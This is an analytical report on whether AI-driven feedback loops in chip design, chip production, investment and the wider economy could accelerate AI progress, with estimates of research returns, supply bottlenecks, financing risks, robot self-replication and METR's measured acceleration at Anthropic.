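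This growth comes partly from buying more chips and partly from buying better ones. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. Together, these give about 2.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the growth comes from spending and one-third from better chips. The chip technology loop would make chips improve faster, and the chip production loop would let factories make more of them.

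### From a design to a working data centre

An improvement that AI makes to a chip must go through several steps before it helps AI research. Engineers describe the circuits in code, simulate them to check that they behave as intended (verification), and lay them out on silicon. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Errors found after tape-out are expensive because the factory has to make new masks, the stencils for printing the circuits.

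Nvidia has begun shipping its Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects their successor, Feynman, in 2028, so new generations arrive about two years apart. Work on each one can begin well before the previous one ships. For the later steps, Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them with memory about 8 weeks before.

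| Step | Time today |
|---|---|
| Design, verification and tape-out | About two years between Nvidia generations |
| From making the logic dies to packaging | About 8 weeks |
| From packaging to shipment | About 8 weeks |
| From sale to operation in a data centre | Three to six months |

Even if AI cut design time to zero, a new chip would still need seven to ten months to reach a working data centre. Some of that time can shrink. CoreWeave, a cloud company, took about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

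Building up a stock of the new chips takes even longer. Nvidia alone will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, more than all companies combined had sold by the end of 2025, so a year's production still roughly doubles the stock. Suppose existing chips provide 1 unit of computing power and factories add 1 unit each year. If a new design doubles the power of every new chip, the total after a year is 3 units instead of 2, which is only 50% more than without the new design.

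Improving the manufacturing process takes longer than designing new chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans to bring its next two major processes into production by 2028 and 2029. Better lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, take even longer because their maker has to build them and install them in a factory before they can be used.

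### What AI does in chip design

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. That older loop was weak because people still did most of the work.

Google's AlphaChip is an early case of AI taking over a whole chip-design task. It arranges the large blocks of a chip by trial and error, with a reward for short wiring and little congestion. Google reported in 2021 that AlphaChip needed less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of its engineers, and the company has used it for its own AI chips. Other researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than conventional layout software. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best, had simplified the design of a circuit for multiplying matrices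 by removing unnecessary bits.

In both cases a computer could score each attempt quickly. Forethought expects AI to automate the rest of chip research later than software research, for three reasons. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, so AI developers have little data to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and many of the experiments have to be physical.

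### The return to hardware research

The estimated return to hardware research is about 5, far above any of the central estimates for language models. It can be derived from two growth rates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is continuous growth of 35% a year. Research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 5.1.

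Bloom and colleagues offer these figures as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, since the same rate of progress now takes 18 times the effort. That is compatible with a return of 5, because transistor counts doubled more than twenty times while effort doubled only about four times. If better chips had supplied the research effort, they would have supplied much more than was needed.

To measure effort, they take the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divide it by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired, even though some of it paid for equipment and materials. The return changes with which spending counts:

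| Research spending counted | Growth of effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share related to semiconductors, judged by patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, semiconductor share | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel's figure is low because the company accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth is a poor measure of the field's. Even so, all four returns are well above 1.

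AI labour alone would probably achieve less, because chip researchers also need test wafers, laboratories and expensive machines, which AI does not supply. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which reduces the return from 5 to about 3. Using a return of 3 in the calibrated condition for explosive growth would raise the share of tasks that AI must do in every sector from 13% to 18%.

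That adjustment assumes that more thinking can replace equipment fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 instead, and equipment stayed fixed, a sixfold increase in AI labour would reduce the weight of thinking in research from 60% to 20% and the return to 1. Unlimited AI labour could then raise research effort to at most 2.5 times its original level. Whether the chip technology loop accelerates may therefore depend on how quickly laboratories can expand, or on how far simulations can replace physical tests.

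The output measure also overstates the return. Transistors per chip can rise because chips get bigger, which does not give a factory more computing power from the same silicon. Computing power per dollar, the quantity that matters for the loop, has grown by about 30% a year for AI chips. If research effort had kept growing at 6.8% a year, this would imply a return of just under 4. Discoveries in other fields may also have contributed to the growth. Bloom and colleagues note that this would make chip research look more productive than it is. It would not weaken their conclusion that the productivity of chip research has fallen, but it would make 5 too high an estimate of the return for a loop that automates only the chip industry's own research.

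Forethought also adjusts its estimate upwards because doubling the quality of chips lets developers train a more capable model as well as run twice as many AI researchers. It guesses that this doubles the return from 3 to 6, then lowers the figure to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and lowers it further because present chip technology is approaching its limits. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, it puts the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself at roughly 65%. These adjustments are rough judgements, and the 60% estimate for thinking matters less than whether the remaining 40% becomes a bottleneck.

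### Factories and the machines inside them

Better chip designs have to compete for space in factories that are already nearly full. TSMC ran its factories at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), so using the rest would add less than 4% to output. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new factory takes two to three years to build, t.media reported.

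The next plants for the 3-nanometre process, which the newest AI chips use, show the same delay. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* gives their start dates as the first half of 2027 in Taiwan, the second half of 2027 in Arizona, and 2028 in Japan. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to the 3-nanometre process. It has raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, but a factory started this year would not open until 2028 or 2029.

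AI could improve existing chip factories sooner than it could build new ones. It could, for example, reduce the share of defective chips or schedule machines better. To shorten construction, robots would have to do physical work at every stage of a long supply chain. Forethought notes that automating the final assembly of a factory is much quicker than automating "the machines that make the machines" inside it. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects China's efforts to build its own to succeed only after 2030.

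Forethought argues that if robots could do all of this work, twice as many robots would build twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in robot technology would then make output more than double. Scarce raw materials could reduce this growth, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Forethought therefore gives the chip production loop about an 80% chance of accelerating by itself.

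The argument covers only the strength of the loop once robots can do everything, not when that will happen or how long each round would take. The rounds may get longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that AI developers once only had to rent a few chips, then had to order tens of thousands, and now need new data centres and factories. Companies also prefer to expand in steps, so that they can stop if a larger model disappoints, and longer lead times make each step slower.

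### Packaging and memory

Advanced packaging, which joins logic dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon, has expanded faster than chip factories. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports a projection that the remaining shortfall will narrow from about 20% of demand early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

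Memory production has been harder to expand. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies and feeds data to the logic dies very quickly. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three have effectively sold out, and that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. It also forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027.

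Switching existing lines from ordinary computer memory to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips can add far fewer gigabytes than it removes. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory can take about three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. At that ratio, a line that made 300 gigabytes of ordinary memory would make about 100 gigabytes for AI chips.

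Better designs can relieve such a shortage without a new factory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses slower memory that is easier to obtain. Huawei intends the chip for processing prompts, which takes a lot of computation but relatively little movement of data. That leaves the scarce memory for chips that generate answers, which have to read the model's parameters repeatedly. AI that found more designs like this could raise output within one chip generation, while a new memory factory was still under construction.

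### Electricity and building sites

Chips also need buildings and power, which take time even in a country that builds quickly, such as China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was operating 20 months later, in June 2025. By August 2026 the site had computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s and a 170-megawatt power supply for its computers. Its buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. Fitting the servers takes only about three months of that, so robots would have to speed up construction itself to make a large difference.

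Robots cannot shorten the wait for a permit, and local opposition can end a project. In autumn 2025, Google withdrew plans for a data centre in Indianapolis and Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. A company that loses a site can look for another, which delays it but does not reduce the number of chips in the world. Opposition would limit the chip loops more if it spread to most places with enough electricity.

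AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips can do more computing with the same power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one. If that holds in practice, a company could replace the chips in an existing data centre and multiply its computing power without a new grid connection. Better chips can therefore partly make up for slow growth in power supply, although they still have to come from factories that are already at capacity.

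### The constraint that binds now

High-bandwidth memory is probably the tightest constraint on the supply of AI chips at present. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones and ordinary computers use most of the remaining logic dies. By outbidding the makers of those devices, AI companies could in principle get about eight times as many logic dies without new factories. They could not get much more high-bandwidth memory this way, because they already buy nearly all of it.

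Advanced logic is close behind as a bottleneck. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, and Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. TSMC's full factories support this, but on their own they don't prove that AI companies go short, since other customers might get fewer wafers instead.

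The evidence that electricity is the main limit is weaker. If chips were piling up for lack of power, the delay between sale and operation should be growing. At the end of 2025, chips equivalent to 12–16 million H100s were probably running, out of 20 million sold. But this estimate assumes a normal delay of three to six months, so it provides no evidence on whether the delay has changed. CoreWeave's falling installation time suggests that finished chips were not sitting unused for long, but CoreWeave is only one company, and power may well be the constraint at particular sites.

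### Chip supply in different countries

Memory limits China much more than it limits the United States. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory under US export controls. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

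More memory alone would not close the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold to 11-fold between 2026 and 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap in total computing power of about 100 to 1. China would make many more chips, but better chip technology elsewhere would cancel much of the gain.

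China's advantage is in energy and raw materials, where *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks it ahead of the G7 and its partners. So far, cheap energy has not made up for weaker chips. China's Horinger data centre uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's data centres. It has about 7% of the computing power of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

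The balance of power among countries could shift if the chip production loop became the main source of growth. Forethought thinks a software intelligence explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips already are. Acceleration through chip technology would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Once robots can build factories, countries that can expand heavy industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would matter more.

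### How chips and software speed each other up

More chips help software research by running more AI researchers and by running more and larger experiments. The experiments matter most if researchers cannot replace large experiments, as in one version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate. Research effort could then grow no faster than the computing power for experiments. With a return to software research of 1 and computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would also grow 2.5-fold a year, no matter how many AI researchers there were. If the chip loops then halved the doubling time of computing power, the doubling time of efficiency would halve too.

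Larger training runs also make designs such as the Transformer more valuable, so a software loop that stalled on a fixed stock of chips could restart when new chips arrived. The new chips would come late, though. At one doubling every six months, software efficiency would double at least once before chips made from a finished design reached a data centre.

Better software in turn makes each chip worth more. Computer hardware normally loses value as newer chips come out, but in 2026 the price of renting AI chips has risen by about 30%. Chiam and colleagues report rising prices even for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is almost two generations old. This is probably because more capable models, especially for programming, can do more valuable work on the same chips. As chips become more valuable, companies have more reason to build chip factories and to use AI in chip design.

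AI developers have so far expanded faster than chip production. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year by taking a growing share of the world's stock, which grew about threefold in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the chip industry could supply it.

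## Investment and the wider economy

AI developers can take a growing share of the world's chips only while they can pay for them. Some of the money comes from customers. A more capable model can do more paid work, so its developer earns more and can buy more chips, data and researchers' time for the next model. The rest comes from investors, who base their funding on what they expect later models to earn. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investment still covers most of their spending.

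If a developer's spending also tripled every year, and each dollar bought 30% more computing power than the year before, its purchases of computing power would grow 3.9-fold a year. OpenAI's computing power has grown at about that rate.

### The loop inside one company

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in 2026 ahead of a stock-market listing. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.95 billion, up 1,127% from a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of data the models process.

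Spending has kept pace. Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo links the third-quarter loss to $5 billion of short-term computing power (*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

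Anthropic has also committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power. Taking in that much revenue would take 13 years at the third quarter's pace, or about two and a half years if revenue tripled every year. Commitments of this size make sense only if better models keep bringing in much more money.

This loop can run for years before it has a visible effect on GDP. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, less than 0.1% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. Some customers also pay for AI with money they would otherwise have spent on other software or on staff, so Anthropic's revenue rises by more than total output does. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that finds chatbots are worth far more to their users than companies earn from them. That extra value goes to users, so it does not fund chip purchases.

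### Capital spending and borrowing

Developers rent much of their computing power from larger companies, which have to build the data centres first. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending of the four largest spenders.

| Billions of dollars | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
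| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it lacked money. Its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

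Software progress also feeds this loop. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds, the same chips could serve ten times as many customers, and a product that now loses money could pay for more chips.

The four companies have nearly used up their own cash and are borrowing to make up the shortfall. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months, from $209 billion a year before. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially sound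 companies. Their combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. It is opaque when companies set up separate legal entities to borrow for data centres and then guarantee the debt, so that outsiders cannot easily tell who would bear a loss. The Bank concluded that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. It also found that AI investment has supported global growth and may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make new data centres more expensive to finance.

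### How the loop can reverse

Investors pay for expected revenue, so investment can fall sharply while actual revenue is still rising. Suppose a developer has a budget of $50 billion, with $20 billion from customers and $30 billion from investors. If investors halve their contribution, the budget falls by 30% even though customer revenue hasn't changed. If the developer has already committed $25 billion to contracts for computing power, spending on everything else, including staff and data, has to fall from $25 billion to $10 billion. The next model is likely to be worse than planned, which gives investors another reason to invest less.

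Recent falls in share prices show how quickly investors can change their minds. In October, Google's parent company Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total revenue and profit fell short of forecasts. Its shares lost almost 13% in one day, their worst day in the company's history (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). In one week of November, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, though prices then partly recovered. The Bank of England found that spillovers to other markets had been limited so far, but warned that lower expectations of AI revenue could strain the financing commitments.

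Alphabet did not cut its spending plan after share prices fell, and it still expects a significant increase in 2027. A drop in share prices affects the supply of chips only if it lasts long enough to change what companies can borrow or what their boards will approve. Even then, the chips already in use would keep running. A financial crisis would therefore slow the growth of computing power, but a software feedback loop strong enough to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips could continue.

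Politics can also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue, leaving less money for further growth.

### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how AI progress would respond if spending on computing power grew more slowly. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need computing power. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then

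growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of computing power

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The return to research is r. The 1 represents the contribution of larger training runs, and r represents the contribution of better algorithms. Halving the growth of computing power halves both contributions, so the horizon grows half as fast.

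The formula requires γ to stay constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with computing power over about four orders of magnitude. The rise levelled off slightly at the top, and they do not treat the test as decisive.

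Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, which doubled every seven months. The two should keep doubling together, according to the formula. If spending stopped growing and only the 30% yearly improvement in chips remained, computing power and the horizon would both eventually double every 32 months.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the doubling time rose from seven months to fourteen, a milestone three doublings away would come 21 months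 late, and one six doublings away would come 42 months late.

The dates are probably too late. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli used, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so AI should advance further before any slowdown begins. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot make up for missing experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Its forecasts apply to a world where computing power is the bottleneck.

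### When spending meets the size of the economy

Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy for ever. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'", an argument Basil Halperin is developing in a forthcoming paper. If the four companies' capital spending grew by 70% a year from its 2026 level of about $730 billion, it would reach $30 trillion in 2033, roughly what the world now invests each year in everything, including housing and roads.

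Growth therefore has to slow within that time, unless AI makes the economy much larger. It may already be slowing. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, an increase of only 37%. If chips also get 30% better per dollar, the computing power these companies buy would grow about 1.8-fold, compared with 2.2-fold at the recent pace. But the companies raised their plans for 2026 by about $90 billion between January and October, and they could do so again. Long lead times are another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that a $300 billion investment, which is enough to require new chip factories, takes four to five years to produce results.

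Once AI spending reaches the largest share of output that society will devote to it, it can grow only as fast as output. If the economy grew by 3% a year and chips improved by 30%, purchases of computing power would grow by 34% a year. To sustain the recent 2.2-fold annual growth, the economy would have to grow by 70% a year. In the long run, the investment loop depends on whether AI can raise total output, not just AI companies' revenue.

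### Narrow and broad capabilities

The software loop needs only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, not the broad ones that raise economic output. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, Cunningham and colleagues add one term to the condition for algorithms:

strength of the loop through narrow capabilities + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. The added term measures how pass-through changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, and each 1% gain in efficiency reduces pass-through by 0.3%. The sum is then 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, algorithms are improving about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. But pass-through has halved, so broad capabilities, and with them AI's usefulness outside AI research, are improving only 0.8 times as fast and continue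 to slow.

Pass-through could fall because many jobs have results that are harder to check than those of algorithm design, and there may be little data from which AI can learn these jobs. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how the gap could close. An AI optimized only for benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either discovery would help in almost any job.

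In practice the boundary is blurry, because programming is a narrow capability that customers pay for. A narrow acceleration could bring in a lot of revenue at first. But the world's spending on software is limited, and once AI companies had captured most of it, they would need broad capabilities to keep growing.

### Weak links

Even broad AI capabilities might raise output slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so the scarcest ones, called weak links, limit total output. The paper sets θ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3.

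Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(θ/(1−θ))

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Share of costs | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that software does now | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all human work | 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
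| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinite software would raise GDP by only 1% or 2% unless θ is fairly high. This deliberately simple calculation leaves out any effect of better software on research, including AI research, and assumes that workers whose tasks disappear do nothing else. If those workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the gain in the second row at θ = 0.3 would be about 50% instead of 20%.

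Jones and Tonetti studied American growth since 1950 to see how fast weak links disappear. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to estimate this for each year. They call this a "heroic measurement". By their estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened.

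They then simulated the future with a model in which automation raises output, output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. One version continues the historical trends in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6% a year | 9.5% a year |
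| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Strength of the whole loop (threshold 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the private business version, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the computer version, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always requires people.

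The slow version is closer to an explosion than its growth rates suggest. With a loop strength of 0.95, growth reaches 19% a year, but only after centuries. In Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the loop's strength, raising θ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the result to about 1.3, which is explosive. A different θ would also change some of their other estimates, so 1.3 is only a rough indication of how much the result depends on θ.

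The model also treats all research as one activity with a return of one-third, which is close to the figure Davidson and colleagues imply for research outside computing but far below any central estimate for AI software. Because no AI industry can advance faster than the rest of the economy in this model, it cannot be used to determine whether a software intelligence explosion would happen. It is better suited to showing how slowly the rest of the economy might respond to one.

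The risks of AI could arrive quickly even if its economic benefits arrive slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links also make an economy easier to damage, because breaking one of them can be very costly. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

### What firms report

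Surveys of firms are consistent with slow effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite one by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, who asked more than 5,000 executives about AI. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies a slight fall in employment.

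The executives' reports of almost no effect over three years are compatible with Anthropic's twelvefold growth, because a few heavy users can account for most of a developer's revenue and a firm may pay for AI well before it has reorganised its work to benefit. The executives were also describing years when AI was much less capable than it is now, so their answers are better evidence of how slowly firms adapt than of what current systems could do for them.

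### Robots that build robots

Forethought argued that robots could multiply themselves, so the chip production loop might accelerate, but left open how fast. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the speed for industry as a whole. Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and argues that it could then also control robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

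The estimate uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and buildings each one holds. As a simplified example, suppose an economy has $100 billion of machines, including robots, that produce $80 billion of goods a year after subtracting the cost of materials, and $10 billion of that replaces worn-out machines. If the remaining $70 billion all goes into new machines, the stock grows at a rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year. Today's economy cannot grow this way because it would have no workers for the extra machines, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could, because the new machines would include robots to do that work.

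Binder finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest, using American production methods from 2017 and no new technology.

| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| With construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

The result hardly changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up a small part of total output. Mining is only about 1% of output, so scarcer minerals would not slow growth much either. If the economy doubled every one to two years, AI spending could keep growing at roughly its recent pace without taking a larger share of output, so the limit on that spending would largely disappear.

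These doubling times describe an economy that is already automated. Getting there takes longer, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

Current production is far below that. Epoch AI finds that robot output doubles about every three years, averaged across all types. A shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That limit is about 30 times current output, which implies that factories now make about 17,000 a year. Reaching ten million from there would take about nine doublings, or 28 years at the present average rate. For Binder's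 schedule to hold, investors must put large sums into robot factories as soon as AI can run them, and those factories must open quickly.

### Parameters and timing

Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that an economy in which machines do every task grows explosively. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider disagreement to weak links, where the two sides differ over parameters. Binder accepts that some tasks might resist automation but expects them to matter little. If people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of labour. This holds even if θ is zero, as long as the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks. If those tasks need rare skills, such as those of an experienced chip engineer, labour runs short much sooner.

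The two sides also measure output differently. Binder counts physical output, such as machines, energy and houses, while Jones and Tonetti measure the value of all goods and services, including care and teaching. If factories doubled their output every year while the supply of human carers stayed the same, goods would become very cheap and care would take up most of people's spending, so GDP could grow far more slowly than physical output. Physical output is the better guide to military power or the supply of chips, but living standards also depend on the services that remain scarce.

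The disagreement about timing is larger. If 4% of the remaining human tasks were automated each year, the faster of Jones and Tonetti's starting rates, it would take 73 years to reduce them to a twentieth of today's level. At 30% a year, it would take a little over eight. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work in AI research. That is faster still, but AI research involves far less physical work than most industries. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper under discussion. The difference is mainly due to earlier automation in the blogger's forecast.

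Binder counts time from the point when AI can do all cognitive work, and treats a few years of slow adoption as minor compared with the uncertainty over whether that point comes in 2030 or 2050. Economic statistics will not settle the question soon. In the private business version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people permanently keep 3% of them. A faster course would show up much earlier in the share of tasks that machines take over each year and the number of robots that factories can build.

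## What has been measured so far

Economic statistics respond slowly to AI, so the best evidence on the feedback loops comes from inside AI companies. Most of it concerns the software loop, and much of it appeared in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small METR team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the combined hours of two or three full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

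Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, could explain the public models' scores with no other change in pace. Adding the internal models raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend. A milder version, with a jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep, also fits the scores well, according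 to dprkay (2026) in the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*.

When METR included models from all developers, the measured acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is the better guide.

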